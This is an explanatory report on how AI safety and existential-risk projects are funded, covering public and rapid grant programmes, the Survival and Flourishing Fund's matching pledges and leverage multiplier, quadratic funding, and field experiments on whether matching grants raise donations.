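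Public proposals can also attract money that a project doesn't need yet. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors quickly gave $9,000, an Open Philanthropy employee who noticed the proposal arranged $5,000, and other donors added $12,000. Leech received $26,000 in total and put the surplus towards the following year's edition. Richardson still endorsed the grant, but one of the two regrantors was less sure. The survey drew only about half as many reader votes as the previous one.

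### A public competition

The founders of grantmaking.ai wanted to make the whole funding decision public. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes a database of AI safety projects that need money, where experienced reviewers and ordinary readers can comment. Anton Makiievskyi, a private donor, put up $1 million for a trial round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, and Manifund handled the payments.

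The organisers opened the round on 29 June 2026 and aimed to decide on every application by 28 July. They received 581 applications and funded 33 (5.7%), with an average grant of $30,303. They screened out 143, which left 438 for three reviewers. To read all of them in that time, each reviewer would have needed to read 15 a day, every day. The reviewers endorsed 91 projects, more than the round had money to fund. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists offers of $30,000 for using hardware sensors to identify what computer chips are being used for, and $15,000 for formalising mathematical safety research in Lean, a proof-checking language.

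Open comments let outsiders correct a reviewer, but they may also make everyone agree too soon. One reader of *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) warned that reviewers might follow the first few comments or favour familiar names, and suggested collecting opinions privately first. The organisers considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round. They also reserved $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which rewards useful criticism but could turn reviewing into a popularity contest. The reviewers were hardly a new set of judges, since Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch are all Manifund regrantors.

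Grantees promised short public updates every quarter, a stricter requirement than many larger grants have. The organisers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the trial went well. They published a retrospective in August, but by November they had not announced a second round.

### Fast grants from a standing team

BlueDot Impact makes by far the most grants of any of these programmes. Its *Rapid Grants* programme offers up to $20,000 for research, computing, events or travel. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. By November 2026 the programme had made 1,359 grants totalling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200. People who need more can apply to BlueDot's slower programmes. BlueDot reports that one of these, *Grants*, has made 84 awards to people changing careers, averaging $63,000, and 19 to new projects and organisations, averaging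 $79,000.

BlueDot began more cautiously, offering course participants $50 to $100 for an initial experiment and up to $500 once they had promising results. It reimbursed them only after they had spent the money. Its first 77 grants totaled just over $50,000. Paying in small stages limited the loss from a bad choice and gave BlueDot some evidence before it paid more. It now pays a lump sum after checks and asks for a short report within 60 days of the work ending. BlueDot can use the report to decide about the next grant, but not to recover money it has already paid.

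BlueDot also tells applicants that they have a better chance if they have taken or taught its courses or are already active in the field. It has seen many of these people work, which helps it decide in five days. But this preference makes it harder for capable outsiders to get funding, and small grants are supposed to bring such people into the field.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes larger urgent grants. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 and runs it with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. It has raised more than $30 million from several donors and made over 150 grants. The 45 that passed through Manifund in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026 averaged about $100,000. There is no open application, so people seeking money must already know Zhang or get his attention, for example by posting on Manifund.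 The fund publishes no full list of grants, and Manifund's database itemises only 9% of the estimated $47 million the fund has given. Its donors may know much more, but outsiders can't judge whether working quickly has lowered the quality of its grants.

| Programme | Time to a decision | Size of grants | Number of grants | Who pays for a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation grants | A week at the earliest | Up to the speculator's budget, typically $400,000 | Probably about 200 for the 2026 round | Tallinn; the speculator loses budget |
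| Lightcone Commons direct grants | One to two weeks intended | Set by each funder | Limited in the first round | The funder; the grantor loses budget |
| Manifund regrants | Often days | About $15,000 on average | 331 by July 2026 | Donors to the programme |
| grantmaking.ai | About a month | $30,303 on average | 33 | Makiievskyi |
| BlueDot rapid grants | Five days on average | About $3,200 on average | 1,359 | BlueDot and its donors |
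| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not published | About $100,000 on Manifund | More than 150 | The fund's donors |

People who choose these grants seldom lose their own money when one fails. Manifund wants to change that for regrantors who work at AI companies and have become rich enough to give. It plans to ask them to fund part of their own budgets. This would give them a stronger reason to be careful, but it would also favour regrantors who can afford to contribute.

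## How are matching grants set up in this field?

A matching grant is money that a funder promises on condition that other people give too. The matching ratio is the number of dollars the funder gives for each dollar from others, so a 2:1 match, also written 2x, adds $2 to every $1 given. The cap is the most the funder will give, the deadline is the date by which the other gifts must arrive, and the eligibility rules determine whose gifts count. The cap divided by the ratio is the amount of outside money that can be matched. With a $100,000 cap and a 2x ratio, the funder matches only the first $50,000 that others give.

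Fundraisers use the word "match" loosely. Under a proportional match, the funder pays at the stated ratio on every eligible dollar up to the cap. Under a challenge grant, the funder pays the full amount if other donors reach a threshold and nothing if they fall short. A lead gift has no conditions, and the funder announces it early in a campaign, hoping others will follow. The table shows a laboratory's total income from each arrangement if the funder offers $100,000, with a 1:1 ratio for the match and a $100,000 threshold for the challenge.

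| Other donors give | Proportional match | Challenge grant | Lead gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $150,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

A donor considering a $1,000 gift has a different reason to give in each case. Under the proportional match, her gift brings in another $1,000 unless the cap has already been reached. Under the challenge grant, it brings in $100,000 if it pushes the total over the threshold, and otherwise nothing. The lead gift doesn't depend on hers, though she may take it as a sign that someone with more time has studied the laboratory and approved of it.

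### Open Philanthropy's match in 2023

In the summer of 2023, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered $2 for every $1 that other people gave to either of two pooled funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the effective altruism community. The offer ran for six months, with a cap of $3.5 million for each fund, and replaced Open Philanthropy's fixed grants to them.

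Both sides wanted the funds to be more independent, since Open Philanthropy had supplied 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's money in 2022 and nearly half of the Long-Term Future Fund's. They hoped small projects would rely less on a single funder and feel freer to disagree with it, and that the funds could support work Open Philanthropy found less promising. Unlike a sudden end to the grants, a match also gave the funds time to find new donors.

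The fixed grants had also given private donors a reason not to give. Linchuan Zhang, writing the funds' appeal as Linch (2023), explained that an extra dollar from the public could previously lead Open Philanthropy to give the funds a dollar less and spend it on its other projects. Under the match, an extra dollar made Open Philanthropy give more. Open Philanthropy's staff cautioned donors not to read the offer as a strong endorsement of the funds. They meant it to amplify the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the funds and liked them, and said the money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in the same field.

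Open Philanthropy would not match donations from any funder who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Matching those donations would have made the funds more dependent on people who were already major funders.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund estimated its funding gap, before any donations, at about $1 million a month, which was how much they thought they could spend on good projects. For six months they wanted $6 million, plus $200,000 towards running costs. They expected about $700,000 in donations without any special effort, which the match would turn into $2.1 million, leaving them $4.1 million short.

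With an uncapped 2:1 match, donors would need to give a third of that sum, about $1.4 million. Zhang asked for another $2 million because Open Philanthropy's match was capped at $3.5 million. Matching the donations already expected would use $1.4 million of the cap, and the first $1.05 million of new donations would use the other $2.1 million. The remaining $950,000 would be unmatched. The Infrastructure Fund needed about $5 million and expected $400,000 in donations. It asked for a further $1.3 million, all of which could be matched under its cap.

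The Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million by mid-September 2023, and by 21 December it had reached the $1.75 million in eligible gifts needed to fill its match. The Infrastructure Fund had used only about $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then, with the deadline at the end of January. Zhang pointed out that a donor who was indifferent between the two funds now had a reason to choose the Infrastructure Fund, since only gifts to it would still be matched.

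Donations rose before the deadline, but not by enough to use the full match. Zhang, Parikh, Besceli and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*, report that Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million in gifts, so it paid about $2 million and kept the other $1.5 million. As Open Philanthropy had intended, other donors' choices determined how much of its money each fund received.

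Missing the rest doesn't seem to have hurt the Infrastructure Fund much either. Its managers had estimated that they could spend $800,000 a month, but they granted $1.39 million in nine and a half months, less than $150,000 a month, and still had about $2.3 million in reserve. They may have become more selective while rethinking the fund's strategy, but their original estimate of the gap was clearly a poor forecast of what they would spend. Donors had relied on it to judge how urgently the fund needed matched money.

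It is also hard to tell from the grant records exactly when Open Philanthropy paid. Good Ventures lists two grants to EA Funds in December 2023, totalling $5,026,513, for grantmaking through the same two funds and for operating expenses. That is close to the roughly $5.5 million that the two matches eventually totalled, but Good Ventures doesn't mention a match in the entry. If these grants were separate from the matches, Open Philanthropy was still giving the funds a lot of unconditional support.

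### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges

Open Philanthropy set the terms of its own match, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which added matching pledges to its S-process in 2025, lets each applicant set the terms. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists the aims of matching as bringing in more donors, making grantees less dependent on the fund, and partly deferring to other donors on how much a grantee should receive.

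An applicant for a matching pledge chooses a ratio between 0.25x and 4x and the amount of outside donations it hopes to have matched. Multiplying the two gives the largest pledge it can receive. It also states how much it wants as a standard grant before any pledge begins, and picks a deadline at the end of the year or at the end of one of the next three quarters. It can exclude particular donors from the match. For example, a laboratory that gets most of its income from one foundation might exclude that foundation so that only gifts from others count.

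The fund divides each award into standard grants and matching pledges in a fixed order. In its example, an imaginary Beta Institute asks for a standard grant of $35,000 and hopes to raise $50,000 from others, matched at 2x, so the largest pledge it can receive is $100,000. The first $35,000 of any award to the institute is a standard grant, the next $100,000 is a pledge, and anything above $135,000 is again a standard grant.

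| Total award | First standard grant | Pledge | Further standard grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $0 |
| $250,000 | $35,000 | $100,000 | $115,000 |

A speculation grant reduces the standard grant first, and the pledge only when no standard grant is left. This order protects the pledge, which is the money the institute can least do without. If the institute had already received a $20,000 speculation grant, a $100,000 award would give it another $15,000 outright and leave the $65,000 pledge unchanged.

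The institute must receive the outside gifts after the fund announces the pledge and before the deadline. Gifts must be in money and come with the donor's contact details, and they can't come directly or indirectly from a funder of the round. Each quarter, grantees can submit copies of their donation receipts and claim what they have earned so far, if it is at least $10,000. Reaching that minimum takes $5,000 in donations at a 2x match and $40,000 at 0.25x.

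The rules are otherwise loose. A gift from a company or a large foundation counts as much as one from an individual. Donors need not know that the pledge exists, and may have promised the money before the fund announced it, as long as they pay afterwards. If a foundation promises a laboratory $100,000 in June, the fund announces a 1x pledge in September, and the foundation pays in October, the laboratory can claim $100,000 from the fund, even though the pledge had no effect on the foundation. A stricter rule would require evidence of each donor's motives, which would be expensive to gather and easy to fake.

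Pledges are not legally binding, and the funder can still refuse to pay if the final checks reveal problems. A donor who gives because of the match is therefore trusting the fund to keep its word.

### The leverage multiplier

Applicants who accept a pledge take on a risk, because they may fail to raise the outside money. In return, the software gives them more weight. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it first calculates what every organisation would receive if it ignored matching. It then uses the evaluators' marginal value curves to value that award in two ways. One value covers the award alone. The other adds the outside gifts that the organisation needs in order to claim its pledge, and allows for the chance that it claims only part. Dividing the second value by the first gives the leverage multiplier:

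leverage multiplier = value of the award plus outside gifts ÷ value of the award alone

The software multiplies every evaluator's curve for that organisation by this multiplier and reruns the whole allocation. An organisation without a pledge has a multiplier of 1, so its curves don't change.

For example, suppose an evaluator thinks that a laboratory's marginal value falls in a straight line from 10 at the first dollar to 0 at $400,000. With *x* thousand dollars already given, she values the next dollar at 10 − *x*/40. The first *x* thousand dollars are worth the area under that line, 10*x* − *x*²/80, in thousands of units. The first $100,000 is thus worth 1,000 − 125 = 875, and the first $200,000 is worth 2,000 − 500 = 1,500. If the laboratory would receive $100,000, entirely as a 1x pledge that it is sure to claim in full, its multiplier is 1,500 ÷ 875, or about 1.71.

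A multiplier of 1.71 can greatly increase an award. After the first $100,000, the evaluator values the next dollar at 7.5, so she would stop there if her other options were also worth 7.5 a dollar. Once the software scales her curve, that dollar counts as nearly 12.9. If her other options stayed at 7.5, the software would keep giving the laboratory money on her behalf until it had $225,000. The laboratory asked for only $100,000 in matched donations, so the last $125,000 would be a standard grant. Because the software multiplies the whole curve, the laboratory gets extra weight even for this $125,000, which it could collect without raising any donations.

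The match ratio also matters. The next table uses the same curve and $100,000 pledge, and assumes the laboratory claims the full pledge.

| Matching ratio | Outside gifts needed | Value of award plus gifts | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | $25,000 | 1,055 | 1.21 |
| 2x | $50,000 | 1,219 | 1.39 |
| 1x | $100,000 | 1,500 | 1.71 |
| 0.5x | $200,000 | 1,875 | 2.14 |
| 0.25x | $400,000 | 2,000 | 2.29 |

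Lower ratios give more weight because they require more outside money, though the gain shrinks as the laboratory nears the most money it can use. Even if the software predicted that the laboratory would raise only half of the $400,000 at 0.25x, the multiplier would be about 1.96, still higher than for a fully claimed 1x pledge. An ambitious applicant therefore has a reason to choose a ratio it may not be able to meet, but the prospect of losing the unclaimed part of the pledge discourages this.

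The formula also credits the pledge with every outside dollar, including dollars that would have arrived anyway. If the laboratory's supporters would have given $100,000 regardless, and the evaluator didn't allow for this when she drew her curve, the fund's money takes the laboratory from $100,000 to $200,000. That increase is worth 1,500 − 875 = 625, less than the software's starting value of 875. A correct adjustment would multiply the curve by about 0.71, but the software multiplies it by 1.71. The error is largest for popular organisations with loyal donors, which can most safely promise to raise money.

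A reader who had been through the process made a similar point in a comment on *Lightcone Commons*, saying that much of this matching isn't really counterfactual. Oliver Habryka's platform has dropped the automatic multiplier and asks evaluators to weigh a pledge like any other evidence about cost-effectiveness. An evaluator who knows that a foundation has already promised the money can ignore the match. Habryka finds the idea of applying for matching grants a bit confusing and doesn't expect many applicants to do it. The platform can still hold back money until others have given.

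### What the 2025 pledges required

Of the $9.71 million in pledges from the 2025 round, $0.88 million overlapped with speculation grants already awarded to the recipients, who would get this money only if they met the matching requirements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the other $8.83 million as 29 separate pledges. To claim all $8.83 million, the organisations would have to raise about $15.4 million from other donors, the sum of their individual requirements.

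| Matching ratio | Number of pledges | Amount pledged | Outside gifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | 4 | $2.27m | $9.09m |
| 0.75x | 1 | $0.21m | $0.27m |
| 1x | 22 | $5.78m | $5.78m |
| 1.5x and 3x | 2 | $0.58m | $0.29m |

Four organisations account for well over half of the outside money: the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on how to improve powerful institutions. The Centre for the Governance of AI had to raise nearly $2.8 million to claim its $696,000, and FAR AI had to raise nearly $2.9 million to claim $719,000. The largest pledge, $1.39 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, matched gifts at 1x but covered only those received by the end of 2025, about three months after the announcement.

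An organisation that has to raise millions of dollars at 0.25x needs large donors more than a public appeal. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, so a grant from Coefficient Giving counted towards the match unless the applicant had excluded it. An organisation about to receive such a grant could in principle have claimed its whole pledge without finding a new donor.

That route may have closed in 2026. The programme continued, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, but Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, had joined Tallinn as a funder. Read strictly, the ban on gifts that come indirectly from a funder would therefore exclude Coefficient's grants. The match would then be a better test of whether an organisation can attract independent support, but large pledges would be much harder to claim because Coefficient provides more than half of the field's money.

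The last of the 2025 deadlines passed on 30 September 2026. The fund's announcement lists only what Tallinn offered, so it doesn't show how much of the $8.83 million the organisations claimed. They may not have claimed all of it. The EA Infrastructure Fund left more than two-fifths of Open Philanthropy's 2x match unclaimed, and most of these organisations had to raise at least twice as much as it did for each matched dollar.

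### Tallinn's other conditional gifts

Tallinn offered the first round of Lightcone Commons $10 million if other funders gave as much, an arrangement that works more like a challenge grant. As Habryka worded the condition, Tallinn would not have matched $9 million from others with $9 million of his own.

The other funders on the tentative list in *Lightcone Commons* would give about $14.3 million in total, well above the $10 million threshold. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, the total would have been $9.3 million, and the condition would have failed unless the two anonymous donors gave more than the minimum listed for them. Moskovitz's decision could therefore have determined whether the round received $15 million. None of the other listed funders had that much influence, since the total would have stayed above $10 million if any one of them had left. The platform later expected a first round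 of about $45 million, so the threshold probably had little effect.

Tallinn combined a lead gift with a proportional match for a prize that Survival and Flourishing Corp announced in October 2026. The prize, of $5 million to $20 million, is for non-governmental bodies that get leading AI companies to help inspect one another's safety before they deploy new systems. The inspections would look for dangers such as a laboratory leak or an AI system escaping its closed test environment. An independent auditor would start and supervise each inspection and contract a rival company to supply expert staff and computing power. The company under inspection would have to agree.

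According to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Tallinn will give at least $5 million to a prize, whatever others give. He will add up to $5 million more at a ratio of 1:2 with other funders. This evidently means $1 from Tallinn for every $2 from them, because the maximum would then be $5 million + $5 million + $10 million = $20 million. If other funders gave $4 million, Tallinn would add $2 million to his first $5 million, for a prize of $11 million.

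Because $5 million is unconditional, a potential auditor can start planning before any other funder commits. Under the Lightcone Commons gift, the auditor would have had to wait to see whether the threshold was met. But the unconditional money also leaves other funders with less influence over how much Tallinn gives, since he would pay half of his maximum even if they gave nothing.

### Quadratic funding

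The matches described so far use the same ratio for every eligible donor. Under quadratic funding, the ratio depends on how many people give and how evenly. The organisers take the square root of each gift, add up the roots and square the result to get the project's total:

total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the individual gifts. A matching pool pays the difference between this total and what the donors gave.

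If four people each give $25, the square roots of their gifts add up to 4 × 5 = 20, so the project receives 20² = $400, of which $100 comes from the donors and $300 from the pool. If one person gives the whole $100, the pool adds nothing. The formula treats broad support as a sign that a project benefits many people, each of whom would otherwise have left the others to pay for it.

This solves the free-rider problem exactly for donors who consider only their own benefit. If *S* is the sum of the square roots of the donations, one more dollar from a donor who has given *c* raises the project's total by about *S*/√*c* dollars, which is 20/5 = $4 in the example. If each dollar the project spends is worth *v* to her, she will keep giving until her last dollar brings her exactly a dollar's worth of benefit. This happens when *v* × *S*/√*c* = 1, or *v* = √*c*/*S*. Adding up *v* over all the donors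 gives *S*/*S* = 1, so the last dollar the project spends is worth one dollar to all of them together, which is where spending on a public good should stop.

This result doesn't hold for altruistic donors, because each of them already counts the benefit to everyone. If four such donors treated the pool's money as free, they would keep giving until the last dollar did only 25 cents' worth of good. They would stop at the right point only if they also counted what the pool's money could have paid for elsewhere.

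The formula also rewards cheating. One person with $100 could open four accounts, give $25 from each and collect the same $300 from the pool as four real donors. Organisers therefore have to verify identities and watch for friends who agree to support one another's projects. When the matches add up to more than the pool contains, organisers usually reduce every project's match in the same proportion, which weakens the incentive to give.

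Quadratic funding suits projects with many small donors, but existential risk research gets most of its money from a few large ones. If Tallinn and Moskovitz each gave $1 million to a laboratory, it would receive $4 million under the formula, and the other $2 million would have to come from a matching pool that few other people could fund.

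## Do matching grants bring in new money?

A match can raise gifts to one charity without increasing total giving to its field. The donors may have given less to a similar charity, or the matching funder may have planned to give its share anyway. A funder also needs to know whether offering a large gift as a match would attract more from other donors than giving it without conditions. The best evidence on how donors respond comes from experiments in which charities sent different versions of a real appeal to randomly chosen people.

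### Do people give more under a match?

In August 2005, an American civil liberties group wrote to 50,083 of its past donors. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List randomly chose two-thirds of them to receive an offer from another member to match their gifts at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1. The rest received the same four-page letter without the offer.

The matching offer raised donations by 19%, from 81 cents a letter to 97 cents, not counting the matching money. The increase came from more people giving, as the response rate rose from 1.8% to 2.2% while the average gift stayed close to $45. Higher match ratios made no detectable difference to donations, so they brought in less new money for each matching dollar.

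| Match offered | Donors' gifts per letter | Extra gifts, compared with no match | Matching money per letter | Extra gifts per matching dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 cents | – | – | – |
| 1:1 | 93.7 cents | 12.4 cents | 93.7 cents | 13 cents |
| 2:1 | 102.6 cents | 21.3 cents | 205.2 cents | 10 cents |
| 3:1 | 93.8 cents | 12.5 cents | 281.4 cents | 4 cents |

The 3:1 match is the best of these offers if the matching donor would otherwise have given the charity nothing, because the charity then collects a total of $3.75 per letter. If the donor would have given the same money anyway, the match brings the charity only 4 extra cents for each dollar the donor puts up.

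The 19% average combines a 55% increase in gifts per letter in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 with almost no effect in the other states. A later paper, *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011), found only weak evidence that matching worked. It tested offers of $1 for every $1 given or $1 for every $3 in two mailings to nearly 20,000 previous donors.

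*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combines 137 estimates of the price elasticity of giving from 26 experimental papers. This elasticity is roughly the percentage change in donations for each 1% change in what a donor pays to get $1 to the charity. A 1:1 match halves that price to 50 cents. The paper's elasticity for matches is −2.44, but this includes the matching money. By the paper's formula, a 1:1 match that changed nobody's behaviour would have an elasticity of −2, because the charity's income would double when the price fell by half.

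The elasticity of donors' own gifts is much smaller, at −0.50 for matches and rebates together, or −0.29 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. At these elasticities, donors would give 25% or 14% more under a 1:1 match, so Karlan and List's 19% is typical. But results vary so widely that a new study could plausibly find donors giving less. In more than half of the studies, participants were giving away money that the researchers had just handed them. In an informal review, Ben Kuhn preferred field experiments because they tend to be larger, more realistic and less prone to publication bias.

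In their review *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, Epperson and Reif (2019) found no field experiment in which raising the match above 1:1 increased donors' own gifts overall. The evidence on ratios below 1:1 is less consistent. In one mailing, a match of 25 cents on the dollar raised gifts by 39%, but German bus passengers were no more likely to offset their carbon emissions when the bus company added a third to their contribution. The effect of low ratios matters to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees because pledges at 0.25x account for about 59% of the outside money they had to raise to claim their 2025 matches in full.

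### Would a gift without conditions raise more?

Karlan and List's control letter didn't mention a major donor, so their 19% increase combines any effect of the match itself with any effect of learning that someone thought the charity deserved a large gift.

Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, worked with the Bavarian State Opera in Munich to separate the effect of matching from the effect of announcing a major donor. In June 2006 the opera house sent 14,000 of its customers one of four letters about a music project for disadvantaged children. One letter mentioned no major donor, and another announced that a donor was giving €60,000. The other two said that this donor would add either 50 cents or €1 to every euro that others gave, up to a total of €60,000. The last column of the table multiplies the response rate by the average gift.

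| Letter | Response rate | Average gift | Gifts per 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major donor | 3.7% | €74 | about €270 |
| Lead gift of €60,000 | 3.5% | €132 | about €460 |
| Match of 50 cents per euro | 4.2% | €101 | about €420 |
| Match of €1 per euro | 4.2% | €92 | about €390 |

Both matches raised more than the letter with no major donor, which agrees with Karlan and List, but announcing the lead gift without a match raised the most. It increased the average donation by 78%, and using the gift for a 1:1 match lost much of that increase. Some donors probably had a rough idea of how much they wanted the project to receive and let the match supply part of it. Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity free to use a large gift as it likes should announce it without a match. If the donor insists on a match, the charity should still accept.

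*Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (Rondeau and List, 2008) describes a much smaller test in which an unconditional lead gift, or "challenge gift", also raised more than a match. The Sierra Club's British Columbia branch wrote to four groups of 750 supporters, asking them to pay for environmental lessons in schools and promising refunds if it missed its target. Of the three groups with a $5,000 target, the one told about a $2,500 lead gift gave $1,620, the one not told about any gift gave $1,375, and the one offered a 1:1 match gave $1,235.

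These totals are inconclusive because only 30 to 37 people gave in each group. The gap between the lead-gift and match groups could easily be due to chance. Without its largest donation of $250, the lead-gift group would have given $1,370, slightly less than the group that was not told about a major donor.

Later comparisons are mixed. According to Epperson and Reif, two more experiments raised somewhat more with a lead gift than with a match, though neither difference was statistically significant, and a third raised about 2.4% more with a 1:1 match. On this evidence, a lead gift works about as well as a match, or better, among fairly prosperous donors. The charity is also certain to receive a lead gift, whereas donors in several of the experiments didn't give enough to use up the matching money. In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck reports an exception from Kyrgyzstan, where matching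 raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people. He attributes this to poor donors being much more sensitive to price, so the result is a poor guide to how people who fund AI research behave.

### What happens when the match ends?

Some of the money a match attracts this year may come out of next year's donations. Every semester, the University of Zurich asks students to add 7 Swiss francs to their fees for a student loan fund and 5 francs for a fund that helps foreign students. For one semester in 2002–03, an anonymous donor offered 600 randomly chosen students a match of 25% or 50% if they gave to both. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, followed the 532 of them who re-enrolled, along with 10,847 other students.

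The match worked modestly while it lasted. The proportion giving to both funds rose by 1.7 percentage points among students offered the match and fell by 2.7 points among the others. But in the next semester, the proportion giving nothing was 4.1 points higher in the matched group, a gap that had been about one point before the experiment. Over the following three semesters, the matched students gave an average of 7.85 francs, compared with 8.20 for the rest.

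About half of that gap existed before the match, and the rest is only marginally significant. The clearest drop came in the first semester after the offer, and the effect then faded. Students who had always given the full 12 francs also cut back. They had given nothing extra during the match, so they weren't making up for earlier generosity. Meier suggests that the offer may have made giving feel less like their own choice, or led them to think that few other students gave. This is one experiment on a small, habitual payment, but it is a reason not to assume that a successful match brings a lasting increase in support.

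### Do these results carry over to existential risk research?

The donors in these experiments were very different from the people who fund most existential risk research. Karlan and List left out anyone who had previously given the civil liberties group more than $1,000, and found that the match worked better on people who had given small amounts before. FAR AI had to raise nearly $2.9 million to claim its 2025 pledge in full, which would take more than 60,000 gifts of $45.

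Large, informed donors could respond either more or less strongly than the recipients of a mailing. Someone deciding whether to send $45 rarely calculates what each dollar will achieve, but a foundation comparing two laboratories may do so. If it believes the offer, a 2:1 match on gifts to one laboratory makes that laboratory look three times as good a use of money. But informed donors are also more likely to consider what the matching funder would have done otherwise, and to ignore the match if they think the funder would have done much the same. News of a lead gift should also matter less to them, because they probably already know which laboratories Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving support.

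The advantage of a lead gift also depends on the lead donor giving the same amount whatever other people give. The opera's letter described a €60,000 gift that did not depend on other donations. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to EA Funds lacked this advantage because they could shrink as other donors gave more.

The 2023 match offers some evidence from the field itself. When EA Funds announced the match, it estimated from recent months that, without extra effort, the Long-Term Future Fund would receive $720,000 over the next six months and the EA Infrastructure Fund $402,000. They received at least $1.75 million and about $1 million in eligible gifts, respectively, roughly two and a half times the estimates. This is a far larger increase than in any of the mailings, but not all of it can be attributed to the match. The fund managers, who had previously spent very little time on fundraising,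 campaigned hard that autumn. The match also ran through December, when charities receive unusually large donations, and there was no comparison group.

The totals also don't show where the extra gifts came from. In reply to the announcement, one volunteer organiser said that effective altruist donors were a limited pool, and that money raised for the funds might otherwise have gone to other important causes. If the money came from other AI safety groups, the field gained nothing. The mailings can't settle this either, because their data cover only gifts to the charity that sent the letter, not what the same people gave elsewhere. Epperson and Reif say competition between fundraisers needs more research.

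### Does a 2:1 match triple a donation?

The main ethical objection to matching is that it misleads donors about what their gifts achieve. A fundraiser who says that a 2:1 match turns $1,000 into $3,000 implies that the other $2,000 would have done no good without the gift. If the funder would have given that money to the same charity anyway, the donor has added only $1,000, the same as without a match. Karlan and List acknowledge that people may see a match as a "marketing trick" for this reason.

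The true effect of her gift depends on where the $2,000 would otherwise have gone. Suppose she thinks that a dollar in its alternative use does *v* times as much good as a dollar in the matched fund. The fund gains $3,000 and the alternative loses $2,000, so her gift is worth as much as

3,000 − 2,000*v*

dollars added to the fund. The table gives the result under three assumptions.

| Where the $2,000 would otherwise go | Change for the fund | Change for other work | Worth of her $1,000 |
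|---|---|---|---|
| To the same fund | +$1,000 | None | $1,000 |
| To the funder's other grants, which she thinks are 80% as good | +$3,000 | −$2,000 | $1,400 |
| To nothing she considers valuable | +$3,000 | None that she values | $3,000 |

The formula also explains the first row, where the alternative is the fund itself and *v* is therefore 1. If she thinks the funder's other grants are one and a half times as good as the fund's, her gift has no net benefit, because the fund's gain is worth exactly as much as the other projects' loss.

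Open Philanthropy's match in 2023 was closest to the second row, because the money would probably have gone to its other grants on long-term risks otherwise. The condition was genuine, since Open Philanthropy kept the $1.5 million that the Infrastructure Fund failed to claim. So EA Funds could truthfully tell donors that giving $1,000 would bring in another $2,000 while the match was unfilled. But it couldn't promise them three times the impact, and a donor who thought Open Philanthropy's other grants were just as good had no reason to care about the match.

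A cap can reduce the effect further. The Long-Term Future Fund's match reached its cap about six weeks before the deadline. A person who gave $1,000 in October drew $2,000 from Open Philanthropy, but she also used up room under the cap that a later donor could have used. If other people gave at least another $1,000 between the day the match reached its cap and the deadline, Open Philanthropy would have paid the fund the same amount without her, and the first row applies to her gift. Gifts to the Infrastructure Fund did bring in more of Open Philanthropy's money, because that fund's match never reached its cap.

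Open Philanthropy paid about $5.5 million into the 2023 match, but it would probably have granted most of that to similar work anyway, so only the $2.75 million from other donors could be new money for the field. If the match was responsible for everything above EA Funds' estimates, it brought in about $1.6 million. If it raised donations by 19%, as in Karlan and List's experiment, it brought in about $440,000. Both rough estimates would be lower if some donors took the money from other groups working on the same risks.

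The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges are more open to the objection. The fund tells applicants that a $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 does more good than a plain $100,000 grant. That is true if the pledge attracts the money, but the fund's loose rules let a laboratory claim a pledge with gifts it would have received anyway. A donor who hears that Tallinn will match her gift should ask whether the laboratory expects to fill the pledge without her, because if it does, she adds only her own money.

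### What can a match achieve without new money?

A match can still be worthwhile if it moves money to better uses. If a donor thinks Open Philanthropy's other grants do half as much good per dollar as the Infrastructure Fund's, her $1,000 could do as much good as $2,000 given without a match, because it also moves $2,000 from those grants to the fund. Someone who prefers the other grants would consider this a loss. Open Philanthropy accepted that possibility when it made the offer, because it wanted to guard against its own blind spots.

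Open Philanthropy also had a good reason to defer to outsiders about these two funds, because their chairs both worked for Open Philanthropy under the same supervisor. Donors who studied the funds before giving their own money provided a more independent opinion. But if donors gave because they took the match as a sign of Open Philanthropy's approval, each side would be deferring to the other and nobody would have evaluated the funds. Open Philanthropy's warning not to read the offer as a strong endorsement was therefore important to the match's purpose. A lower ratio might have served that purpose just as well, since the experiments suggest that a 1:1 match attracts about as much from donors as a 2:1 match.

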